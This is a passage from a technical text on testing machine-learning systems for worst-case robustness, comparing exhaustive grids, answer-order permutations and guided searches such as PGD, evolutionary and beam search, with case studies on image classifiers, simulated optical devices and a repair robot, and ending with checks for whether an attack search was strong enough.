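| One random perturbation | 60.9 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Gradient search | 62.7 | 33.2 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Full grid | 2.8 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate of robustness depends almost entirely on the search method. The gradient search lowered accuracy slightly less than one random draw did, because the error surface has many low peaks where it gets stuck. Ten random draws lowered accuracy far more, but at least 17% of the images were classified correctly on all ten draws and misclassified somewhere on the grid.

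The images also differ greatly in how easily they fail. If each had the same 39% failure rate, only 0.7% would survive ten draws, but 20.1% did.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether shifts and rotations lower accuracy only because they push important parts of the picture out of view. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image visible and trained networks on the bordered images. The standard CIFAR-10 network still scored only 6.6% on the grid.

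### Conclusions that the grid reversed

On ImageNet, data augmentation raised accuracy on random perturbations from 63.4% to 68.6%, but it raised accuracy on the full grid only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by ten points. A developer who tested only random perturbations would therefore overestimate its benefit. Augmentation helped much more on CIFAR-10, where it raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, training on the most harmful of ten perturbations drawn for each image worked better than augmentation, reaching 52.8% on the grid with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

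The other reversal is in the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks. The standard network is more accurate than the pixel-robust one on all three tests that need less computation, but less accurate on the full grid, where it scores 2.8% and the pixel-robust network scores 6.0%. The gap is about 320 of the 10,000 test images, which is too large to be chance. Both networks would still do poorly against an attacker who can choose the rotation.

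On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gradient search was wrong in the opposite direction. The pixel-robust network scored slightly higher than the standard one under the gradient search (81.2% to 79.8%), but much lower on the grid (1.2% to 26.0%).

These results also show that, when evaluations are limited, running the full grid on a small random sample of images can estimate grid accuracy better than trying a few random perturbations on every image. A worst-of-10 test of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 100,000 evaluations, enough to run the full grid on 129 randomly chosen images. The model would classify about four of those images correctly at every grid point, which gives a 95% interval for grid accuracy of roughly 1% to 8%. The worst-of-10 estimate of 20.1% is 17 points too high, and adding more images would not correct it.

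### Repetitions on newer models

Later image models show the same pattern, though they are less fragile. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two models trained on very large datasets. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop given to the model within a larger picture. With shifts of up to nine pixels, a random shift left DINOv2's label unchanged 95.9% of the time, but only 84.2% of images kept their label under every shift. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 90.5% and 65.3%.

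In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied the same 27 small alterations to every image, including shifts, crops, rotations and overlaid text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, changed its answer on 7% of the altered images. But for 36% of the original images, at least one of the 27 alterations changed the answer. Horizontal shifts alone changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images.

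Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found almost the same gap in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, between 7.9% of altered images and 37.6% of original images.

The larger figure in each pair depends on how many perturbations are on the list. Adding a perturbation can raise the share of affected images but never lower it, so results from studies with different lists are not directly comparable.

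A changed answer is also not always a failure. When Wani and colleagues shifted images, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right, so average accuracy hardly changed even though the model was unstable.

### Every order of the answer options

For multiple-choice questions, exhaustive search takes little enough computation to be routine. Zong and colleagues found that Llama2-13B answered 52.2% of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but gave the right answer under every order of the answer options for only 18.3%.

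Testing every member of a set can change a ranking even when the set has only two members. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 beat InternLM-20B by 87.9% to 85.2% with the options in their original order. When Zong and colleagues required a right answer in both orders, InternLM-20B led by 82.9% to 81.4%. The weaker Llama2-7B fell from 61.8% to 8.2%. One would expect a large drop like this from a model that mostly picks the same position. A model that always chose the first option would be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it would score zero.

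Testers who can't run all 24 orders of a four-option question often run a subset. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, ran every order on ten models to see how well smaller sets predict the full result. They measured the share of questions on which a model's answer changes at least once, and compared this share across models and benchmarks. The share measured with two random orders accounted for 48% of the variation in the share measured with all 24. The four cyclic orders, which move every option along by one place at a time, accounted for 95%.

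The four cyclic orders are therefore good for comparing models, but they understate how often answers change. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, used them on 1,140 MMLU questions and found that the answer changed on 20.3% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, because testing the other 20 orders could only raise them.

### Two-edit failures that greedy search never finds

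Exhaustive search is especially useful when a system fails only after several changes at once. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studies systems that infer a small program from a few examples, as some spreadsheets do. Given "Ada" for "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace" for "Grace Hopper", the system infers that it should return the first word. If someone changes "Grace" to "Hopper", then "return the second word" fits the examples as well as "return the first word" does, and the system may choose it. This perturbation is an intervention because it alters the examples the system learns from.

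Si and Zhang built tasks in which the intended program and a rival disagree on one, two or three examples, with 30 tasks of each kind. The attacker could replace the outputs of up to $k$ of the $n$ examples. With three possible replacements for each output, the number of corrupted sets is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{n}{j}3^j$$

With six examples and up to two edits, there are $18 + 135 = 153$ perturbations, and with seven examples there are 210. Both sets are small enough to test in full.

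When the programs disagreed on two or three examples, no single edit caused a failure. With two edits, exhaustive search found failures in all 60 of these tasks, while greedy search found none. Greedy search keeps the most harmful single edit and then looks for the best second edit. Here no single edit did any harm, so the search had no basis for choosing the first one. A tester who relied on greedy search would have wrongly declared all 60 tasks robust to two edits.

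Si and Zhang also tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step instead of one. With a width of 32, it found every failure that exhaustive search found. This is limited evidence for beam search, because there were only 18 or 21 possible first edits and the beam could keep them all. In a larger problem it would have to drop most first edits, and if they all looked equally harmless, it could drop the ones that lead to failures.

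### Gaps in the grid and in the list

A grid search leaves the points between grid points untested. On ImageNet, the shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tested were 12 pixels apart, so an untested shift could be up to 6 pixels from the nearest tested one both horizontally and vertically. Shifman and Weiss found that shifts of a single pixel can change DINOv2's label on more than 6% of images. The grid accuracy of 31.4% is thus an upper bound on accuracy over all the shifts and rotations in the range. Results at neighbouring grid points are also an unreliable guide to the points between them, because Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network often lie in separate intervals with harmless angles between them.

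Some systems pass at every point on a grid and fail only between the points. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested image classifiers designed to give the same output after any whole-pixel shift, provided that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. On a grid of 169 whole-pixel shifts, the larger classifier kept its full accuracy of 81.3% and the smaller one its 68.4%. On a grid of half-pixel shifts, their accuracies fell to 78.2% and 62.9%, although that grid extended only half as far. A tester who used only the first grid would have reported perfect robustness to shifts.

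To extend a result from the grid to the points between, the tester needs a limit on how fast the system's output can change. Let $m(\delta)$ be the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every perturbation $\delta$ in the set lies within distance $h$ of some grid point $g$. Then

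$$m(\delta) \ge m(g) - Lh$$

If the margin exceeds $Lh$ at every grid point, no perturbation in the range causes a failure. For example, suppose a rotation of one degree can change the margin by at most 0.2. If the grid angles are two degrees apart, every angle in the range is within one degree of a grid angle, so a margin above 0.2 at all 31 grid angles rules out failure throughout the range.

The difficulty is finding a valid $L$. The steepest change a tester has observed may not be the steepest there is, so $L$ has to come from analyzing the system. Some proof methods do this by dividing the range into small regions and bounding the output on each.

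A finer grid reduces $h$, but the number of points rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving the spacing in all three directions increases the grid from 775 points to 4,941. For 32 knobs, a grid with three values per knob has about 1.9 quadrillion points. Testing only the corners of the box finds the worst case if the error is largest at a corner, as in the additive model, but a real device's error may be largest when some knobs are at intermediate values.

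A list of discrete perturbations has a similar limit, because the tester chooses what goes on it. In one of Si and Zhang's tasks, which removes a country name from the end of a text, a search with 20 candidate replacements found no harmful edit, but a search with 100 found at least one. Si and Zhang also report that no two-edit corruption succeeded on 66 other tasks with five examples each. That search used two replacements per example, or 50 corrupted sets per task, out of an unlimited number of possible texts. They call such results exact only within the pool of candidates.

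### Symmetry and limits on size

If several perturbations provably lead to the same output, a tester needs to run only one of them, which can sometimes cover the whole set in far fewer runs. For the classifiers that ignore whole-pixel shifts, the 169 half-pixel shifts fall into four groups: those with no half-pixel offset, a horizontal one only, a vertical one only, or both. Shifts in the same group differ by whole pixels, so four runs, one per group, cover the grid.

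Developers can also design a system so that a perturbation cannot change its output. Hanna and Feng had models score each answer option separately, without seeing the others, so the order of the options could not affect the scores. This removes the need to test all 24 orders of four options, but the model can no longer compare them. On questions with options such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options together.

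The symmetry has to follow from the way the system works. Finding the same output in a few trials doesn't establish it.

A tester can also shrink the set by limiting how many knobs may move at once. If each of 32 knobs can stay at its centre or move to either end, and at most two may move, there are 2,049 settings. If up to three may move, there are 41,729. The test still covers the whole claim if the claim has the same limit, as in "no two wrong examples can mislead the system". Otherwise, the tester has checked a narrower claim.

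### Combinatorial testing

Software engineers use a less restrictive method, t-way testing. All the parameters may vary at once, and for every choice of $t$ parameters, each combination of their values must appear in at least one test. A set of tests with this property is a covering array.

For the grid of shifts and rotations, 155 of the 775 points are enough to cover every pair of values from two different parameters. The tester runs each of the 31 angles with each of the 5 horizontal shifts, and varies the vertical shift so that each of its values also appears with every angle and every horizontal shift. If the tester instead chose 155 points at random, any particular pair of an angle and a horizontal shift would have about a one-in-three chance of going untested. The saving grows with the number of parameters. For 32 knobs, eight runs can cover every pair of end positions, while testing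 every combination of end positions would take 4.3 billion.

In *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) trace the empirical justification to studies between 1999 and 2004 by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that one or two parameters cause most software failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2, which a test of all pairs can expose. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of the failures in a web server, and three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90%.

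NIST also cites several studies in which tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, and describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive", within reason. According to a tutorial by SBA Research (2019), the assurance is strong when all faults involve $t$ or fewer variables, but timing problems and more complex interactions, among other issues, remain open. The tester also has to choose which values of each parameter to include.

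It is less clear whether the rule holds for neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used covering arrays to generate tests for deep learning, and that the method assumes most failures involve only a few perturbations.

In the MNIST results of Engstrom and colleagues, shifts alone broke 10.2% of the digits for the standard network and rotations alone broke 29.0%, but the full grid broke 74.0%. At least 34.8% of the digits therefore fail only when a shift and a rotation occur together, and testing one kind of change at a time would miss all of them. A test of all pairs would catch every failure that depends only on the angle and one of the two shifts. But if a digit fails at only one of the 775 points, a suite of 155 has a one-in-five chance of including that point.

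Covering arrays also work poorly when errors build up from many small contributions, as in the additive model with 32 equal slopes. The tester doesn't know which end of each knob's range is harmful when choosing the eight runs that cover every pair, so the worst run typically reaches only about a quarter of the worst excess. Testing the knobs one at a time, in 33 runs, does far better.

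## Searching for the worst case in a large set

A guided search can find harmful perturbations that random sampling almost never finds, even in sets far too large to enumerate. The main methods differ in how they use the errors measured so far to choose the next perturbation to test.

These search methods all work best with a graded score. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so before the first failure it doesn't show which changes bring the search closer to one. Testers therefore look for inputs that raise the loss or lower the margin of the correct label. Greedy search missed the failures that required two edits in Si and Zhang's tasks because no single edit made the score worse.

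### Following the gradient

Projected gradient ascent is the standard search for networks whose weights the tester can read. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative. The update rule that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use is, in the notation for perturbations,

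$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta_t),\,y\big)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_S$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the perturbation set $S$ with the nearest point inside it. For an image with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, the search runs as follows:

1. Start from a random pattern of noise within the radius.
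2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the harmful direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the label changes.

A gradient-based search can be much faster than sampling, as the additive model with 32 knobs shows. The signs of the model's gradient are the signs of the slopes, so every step leads towards the worst corner. With a step size of 0.25, a search from the centre reaches that corner in four steps, whereas a million random draws get only about halfway.

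Each step takes one run of the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and the backward pass typically takes about as much computation as two more runs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps with three random restarts and kept the worst result for each image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a strong attack can need thousands of steps to measure robustness accurately, so 20 may not be enough.

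PGD works well when the error surface is smooth and its peaks are about equally high. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, so it hardly mattered which one a search found. By the rule of three, any much higher peak around those images would attract fewer than about 0.003% of random starts. Mądry and colleagues accept that such isolated peaks may exist. When Engstrom and colleagues tested shifts and rotations, however, the error surface had many low peaks that trapped the gradient search.

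### Random local search

If the tester can see the system's scores but not its gradients, random local search is the simplest option. The tester makes a small random change to the current perturbation, runs the system once, and keeps the change only if it worsens the system's score. Optimisation papers often call this "random search", but testers use that name for independent random draws. Unlike those draws, the trials in a local search build on the changes already kept.

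How the tester draws the changes matters a great deal. *Square Attack* (2019) alters one small square of the image at a time. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapts random search to attacks that may change only a few pixels but may give them any colour. It starts with randomly chosen pixels and extreme colours, then replaces some of the pixels with others at each step. It replaces fewer pixels as the search goes on, so that early steps explore and later ones refine.

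Local search can beat gradient methods even when gradients are available. Croce and colleagues used it to raise the error of an ImageNet network to 98.2% by altering at most 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each image, with no more than 10,000 runs of the network per image. The best comparable gradient attack reached 87.0%. The gradient describes the effect of small changes in brightness, but the main problem here is the discrete choice of which pixels to alter.

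Local search can also test systems whose gradients take too much computation. Croce and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that perform 50 optimisation steps, repeated 1,000 times, for every prediction. An earlier attack that altered 12 pixels had produced error rates of 31% and 23%. Their local search produced 55% and 51%, showing that the classifiers were much less robust than the earlier attack had suggested.

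A local search needs one run per step, but the runs must happen one after another because each result determines the next change. The search can also get stuck before it finds the largest error, if every small change from that point makes the error smaller.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a whole population of perturbations. In each generation, the tester creates new candidates from the existing ones, runs them all, and keeps the most harmful. Three common versions differ in how they create and select candidates:

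- A genetic algorithm combines two parents and adds random mutations. In one text attack that *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes, each word of the new sentence comes from one of two parent sentences, chosen at random.
- Differential evolution takes the difference between two members and adds a multiple of it to a third. The steps are large while the population is spread out and become smaller as it gathers around a peak.
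- CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud to favour the directions in which the best candidates lay.

These methods need only the error of each candidate, and the tester can run a whole generation in parallel. They suit rough surfaces with several peaks, where a single climb would probably end on a low peak. However, they need many evaluations. One differential evolution run on 32 knobs, with a population of 256 and 12 generations after the first, takes 3,328.

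### Changing one thing at a time

In coordinate ascent, the tester changes one knob, keeps the change if the error rises, and moves to the next. If each knob can only be set to one end of its range or the other, a single sweep of 32 knobs takes 33 runs and finds the worst case whenever the more harmful end of each knob is the same regardless of the other knobs, as in the additive model. The sweep can miss failures that require two knobs to change together. A version that tries only the ends of each range also misses any worst case in between.

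Beam search is designed for perturbations made of a sequence of edits, such as word replacements. At each stage, the tester tries every possible next edit on each of the $b$ best partial solutions and keeps the $b$ most harmful results. Setting $b=1$ gives greedy search. Suppose a sentence has 20 words with ten possible replacements for each, and the tester may replace up to two words. Greedy search takes 390 runs of the model, beam search with a width of 8 takes at most 1,720, and exhaustive search takes 19,200.

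A faster form of greedy search first ranks the words by importance, for example by deleting each in turn and recording how much the score changes. It then tries replacements only for the top words, which takes about 40 runs here. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) recommend this form for long texts or when time is short. Otherwise they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidates moves towards the best solutions found so far. Both greedy and beam search need only scores.

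### Restarts

A search that climbs to a nearby peak can miss a higher one elsewhere, so testers run it from several starting points and keep the worst result. If a share $q$ of random starts leads to the highest peak, at least one of $m$ starts reaches it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

The formula is the same as for random draws, so 59 starts have a 95% chance of reaching a peak that attracts 5% of starts. Searching from each start has an advantage over random draws because a peak can attract starts from a region far larger than the region of harmful perturbations around it.

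The starting points can be chosen rather than drawn at random. Roy and colleagues started half of their gradient searches from the worst devices that other methods had found. They also avoided starting at the exact centre of the tolerances, where the gradient for the alignment shifts is zero in their simulator. A gradient search that began there would leave those shifts unchanged at first, so they began slightly off centre.

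### Why the budgets must match

Almost any search looks better than random sampling if it gets more tries. In the additive model with 32 knobs, the largest of 1,000 random errors reaches 33% of the worst excess, and the largest of 16,256 reaches about 40%. If a guided search used 16,256 evaluations and the random test only 1,000, part of the search's advantage would come from the extra evaluations rather than the guidance. The evaluation count should also include the computation used for gradients.

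The perturbation set must also be the same. Yoo and colleagues point out that new text attacks often came with new rules about which edits were allowed. Without a further test, nobody could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better search or from looser rules.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) compared ways of searching for natural inputs on which a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, performs badly. Each search could test only 64 of the 12,016 candidates. Random search crossed the failure threshold in 10.9% of runs. A search that picked the next candidate using a statistical model fitted to the results so far did so in 40.6%, and a purpose-built search did so in 54.7%.

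The random result implies that only about 0.2% of the candidates, or some 20, exceed the threshold. The average highest score found differed much less than the success rates did, at 1.51 for random search and 1.57 for the purpose-built search. The success rates differ so much partly because the threshold, 1.60, was just above both averages.

A guided search can fail when the measurements are noisy. *CADAQUES* (2026) compared three strategies for locating a critical region, running ten trials of each with the same budget. Random search had the smallest median error, 0.069, against 0.086 for a search guided by a statistical model. A third strategy, which searched more and more closely around the best point so far, failed in five of its ten trials, mainly because noise made a wrong point look best and the search then concentrated on it. Ten trials are too few to rank the strategies, but they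 give no sign that guidance helped.

### The search for bad optical devices

The study by Roy and colleagues is an unusually thorough comparison of guided and random search. Their simulated processor does part of the computation in a neural network that predicts the solution of a physical equation. It has four optical layers, each with eight adjustable parameters, including the sideways shift of a filter (up to 0.3 pixel either way), the blur between neighbouring pixels and the contrast between light and dark.

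The 120 models cover four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. The tasks are flow through a porous material, the swirl of a fluid, flow in a box with a moving lid, and flow in a heat exchanger. One training method kept every knob at its centre and varied only the random fabrication errors. The other five also varied the knobs, so 100 of the models were trained on devices from the whole range of tolerances.

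For each model, Roy and colleagues ran five kinds of search alongside the 1,000 random draws:

| Search | Runs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners | 200 devices | 200 |
| Coordinate ascent over corners | 1 | 1,024 |
| Differential evolution | 3 of 3,328 | 9,984 |
| PGD, 30 steps | 8 starts of 31 | 248 |
| CMA-ES | 4 of 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Total | | 16,256 |

Each evaluation measured a device's mean error over 64 inputs. The device with the highest error in any search became the "searched device", and they measured its error again on different inputs. Their main result is the ratio

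$$R_N = \frac{\text{error of the searched device}}{\text{largest error among } N \text{ random devices}}$$

The comparison slightly favours random testing, because the largest random error comes directly from the second set of inputs, while the search had to choose its device using the first set.

$R_{200}$ ranged from 1.08 to 3.10, with a median of 1.79, and $R_{1000}$ ranged from 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63. Roy and colleagues also drew new fabrication errors 20 times, instead of holding them fixed, and added detector noise. Under these conditions, the searched knob settings still had a higher average error than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models.

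The search had used 16 times as many evaluations as the random test, so they also ran random sampling with the full 16,256 evaluations on 24 of the models. The device found by the search still had 1.21 to 2.26 times the error of the worst device sampled. Spreading the samples more evenly over the tolerances made almost no difference (1.19 to 2.16).

For four models, they went on to test 100,000 random devices. The table gives the largest errors, in percent, on the inputs used for the search.

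| Task | Worst of 1,000 | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material | 3.03 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 5.41 |
| Fluid swirl | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 26.2 |
| Moving lid | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Heat exchanger | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.599 | 1.27 |

Randomly sampling a hundred times as many devices raised the largest error found by only 7% to 34%. That error was still between 0.47 and 0.68 times the error found by search.

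### Which searches succeeded

Most of the 16,256 evaluations were unnecessary for many models. On three of the four tasks, for models trained across the tolerances, 30 gradient steps from near the centre reached on average 97% to 100% of the highest error that any method found. This took 31 evaluations, or the equivalent of about 90 if a gradient takes as much computation as two runs. The worst of 1,000 random devices typically reached 42% to 71% of that error.

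No single method was best in every case. Coordinate ascent found the worst device for 13 of the 20 models trained with the knobs at their centres. Combining methods helped on the moving-lid task, where gradient steps that started at a device another method had found led to the worst device for 17 of the 25 models trained across the tolerances.

With 16,256 evaluations, random corners came within 10% of the error found by search in 8 of the 24 models, including all four trained with the knobs at their centres. But on the heat exchanger, search found errors 1.52 to 1.90 times that of the worst corner for four of the six models.

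### Searching for the right error

A search for the largest overall error can miss the largest error in the quantity an engineer needs, such as the mean pressure in the heat exchanger. In 6 of 30 models, the device that the search found to have the largest overall error had a smaller pressure error than the worst random device. In one model, 297 of the 1,000 random devices had a pressure error at least as large as that of the device the search found, although that device's overall error was 2.4 times the largest among the random devices.

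Roy and colleagues therefore searched again for the largest pressure error, with 7,000 evaluations per model. In all 39 heat-exchanger models, including nine with a more detailed simulation of the optics, the search found a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices had. In 11 of the models, the search found errors above 1%, ranging from 1.01% to 1.76%, while no random device exceeded 1%. These 11 models would easily have passed the 59-run test used in nuclear safety analysis, which would have given limits of 0.29% to 0.59%.

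The number of such cases depends on the threshold, which Roy and colleagues chose as an illustration. In other models, random testing also found devices over the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, five models passed the 59-run test and failed the search, but up to 0.8% of their random devices were over the threshold.

### The worst device was often a sharp one

Roy and colleagues found that the most degraded device, with the most blur and the poorest alignment, is often not the worst, so an engineer who skips the search and tests only that device may miss the worst case. They examined six models trained across the tolerances, on three tasks. In every layer, the devices found by the search had the least blur that the tolerances allow, and nearly all the alignment shifts were close to zero. The contrast was at its lowest.

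The models may have adapted to the blur in their training devices and performed worse without it, but the study does not isolate the cause. In the more detailed simulation, the pattern appeared in all six heat-exchanger models trained across the tolerances but in only two of the six for the porous material.

The near-zero shifts help explain why corners did poorly on the heat exchanger, since a corner has every shift at its maximum. In a further experiment, Roy and colleagues used the same eight settings in all four layers, which left only 256 corners, so they could test them all. The worst device found was a corner in only 6 of 18 models.

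Random sampling also came closer to the search when there were fewer independent parameters, with $R_{200}$ falling to between 1.07 and 1.44. In nine models, widening all the tolerances from a quarter of their standard width to twice the standard width raised the average error in random samples by 4% to 75%, while the error found by search grew by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1. An engineer who looked only at the average could therefore underestimate the harm from using cheaper, looser parts.

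Guided search also helped in training. Roy and colleagues took models trained on random devices and trained them further. In half of the batches, they used a device found by two gradient steps. Compared with further training on random devices alone, this lowered the error found by search in all 20 pairs of models, and the average reduction ranged from 13% to 44% depending on the task. The improvement also held against search methods that the training had not used.

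The study is entirely a simulation. Its tolerances are representative values, not those of a particular product, and real manufacturing errors may not be uniform or independent. Differential evolution and CMA-ES were still finding worse devices when their budgets ran out, and an attempt to prove an upper bound over the full tolerances gave a number too large to be useful. The size of the gap on real hardware is therefore unknown, but the study shows very clearly that random sampling failed to find the worst simulated devices.

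### Screw detection in a repair robot

A second comparison comes from software for a robot that refurbishes laptops. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three neural networks that find screws in camera images. If a network misses a screw or gets its position wrong, the robot can leave the repair incomplete or damage the laptop.

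Each perturbation was a soft-edged coloured spot on or near an object in the image. Seven numbers described it: two for its position, one each for its radius and the softness of its edge, and three for the change in colour. The search used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that optimises for several goals at once. The goals were to lower the network's confidence, make its boxes around the objects less accurate, and keep the spot small and faint. NSGA-II gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on every goal and, among those, to ones that differ from the rest.

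Guided and random search each had 20,000 evaluations per run, with ten runs on each of 802 images. The table shows the share of the resulting perturbations that made the network fail.

| Network trained on | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and similar objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Screws, similar objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The guided search also caused failures with spots that were 26% to 74% smaller on a measure that combines area and strength. The 802 images came from the networks' training data, but the guided search also did better on 25 separate images.

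These percentages describe the set of perturbations each search produced, so they are not failure rates. A search that also aims for small, faint spots will keep some that are too mild to cause a failure. The percentages do show that guidance helped at equal budget, even with only seven numbers to adjust. Isaku and colleagues note that three networks from one industrial project may not represent other systems.

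### Choosing a method

The tester should first check whether an exhaustive search fits the search budget, because no guided search can find a worse case than an exhaustive one. If it doesn't fit, the choice of search method depends mainly on the tester's access to the system and on how many evaluations the budget allows.

| Situation | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| The budget covers every member of the set | Exhaustive search |
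| Continuous settings, gradients available | PGD from several starts, with about 30 steps each as a first check |
| Continuous settings, scores only, hundreds of evaluations | Coordinate ascent, with restarts |
| Continuous settings, scores only, thousands of evaluations | Evolutionary search |
| A choice of which parts to change, such as pixels | Random local search |
| A short sequence of edits, such as word replacements | Beam search, or greedy search if the text is long |
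| Fewer than about 100 evaluations | A search guided by a statistical model or another fast substitute for the system |

The last row applies when every evaluation takes minutes or hours, as in a detailed driving simulator. A fast substitute, called a surrogate, predicts which candidates will fail, and the tester runs the real simulator only on the most promising ones. *DreamTest* (2026) uses this approach to test agents trained by trial and error, and gives every method the same number of simulator runs. It also counts distinct kinds of failure, since a search can use up its runs on near-copies of the first failure it finds. If the results are noisy, the tester should repeat the most promising runs before concentrating on them.

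One search method is rarely enough. PGD was nearly always the best search on three of the optical tasks, but it did no better than a single random draw on rotated CIFAR-10 images, and a tester could not have known in advance which case applied. It is therefore worth keeping part of the budget for a second search that works differently, such as coordinate ascent after PGD, and starting some of the gradient runs from its results. Comparing the results with a random sample of the same size shows whether the guided search helped.

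## Checking whether a search was strong enough

A search can find no failures because the system is robust or because the search was too weak. Both cases produce high accuracy under attack and no error message, so the tester needs separate evidence of how strong the search was.

Most research on this problem concerns defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it resist attack. Researchers who propose a defence usually also run the search that tests it, and many have used a search that was too weak.

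### How searches fail silently

The best-known cause is gradient masking, in which failures exist but the system's gradients are useless for finding them. This can happen very easily. For a classifier with two labels, a common loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin of the correct label. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a margin of 2, this factor is −0.12. If a developer multiplies all the classifier's scores by 100, no label changes, so the worst-case error stays the same. But the margin becomes 200 and the factor becomes about $-10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the classifier appears to withstand the attack. Signs of masking are a gradient of exactly zero, or a gradient-free search that finds failures PGD missed. Here, the tester can fix the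 problem by maximising the negative of the margin instead of the loss.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. A step such as rounding may have no usable gradient, random noise may change the gradient from run to run, and a very long chain of computations may make the gradient vanish or explode.

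A search can also use a poor objective. Suppose a detector rejects suspicious inputs before they reach a classifier. A search that only raises the classifier's loss may find many inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but the detector may reject them all. A score that keeps improving while the complete system never fails is a sign of this problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found published tests whose objective was so poorly chosen that even a perfect optimiser might not have produced a failure.

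If the error surface has many local maxima, as it did for rotated images, different starting points lead to very different errors, and extra restarts keep finding new failures. Where the surface is flat, no single change affects the score, so all the candidates in a greedy search tie. This happened in the tasks where only a pair of edits caused a failure. In such cases, the tester can try pairs of changes or look for a finer-grained score.

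A simpler problem is that the search takes too few steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite two defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. To detect an unfinished search, they track the best loss so far. If at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last 10 steps, the search needs more steps or larger ones. They also found a bug in four widely used software libraries, whose PGD code returned the last perturbation it had tried even if an earlier one had made the model fail.

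Finally, the system under test may be random. Repeated runs on the same input then give different losses, and a gradient from a single run may point in a poor direction. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ runs, each with its own random draw $r_i$:

$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L\big(f_r(x+\delta),y\big)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f_{r_i}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

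### Six checks

The checks below come mainly from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, although Athalye and colleagues had already listed several of the warning signs.

1. Run a random search with the same budget. The guided search should find failures on more inputs, and there should be very few inputs on which only the random search succeeds. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a longer test, with a few hundred thousand random draws on each of about a hundred inputs.
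2. Double the number of steps. If this produces more failures, keep doubling until it doesn't. Many steps must also do better than one. At a radius of 8/255, gradient searches on photographs usually settle within 1,000 steps, but one published case needed a million.
3. Remove the limit on the perturbation. Failures must reach 100%, because an unlimited attacker can swap the image for a different one. Raising the limit must never reduce the number of failures. Once each pixel can change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so any accuracy above random guessing means that the search is faulty.
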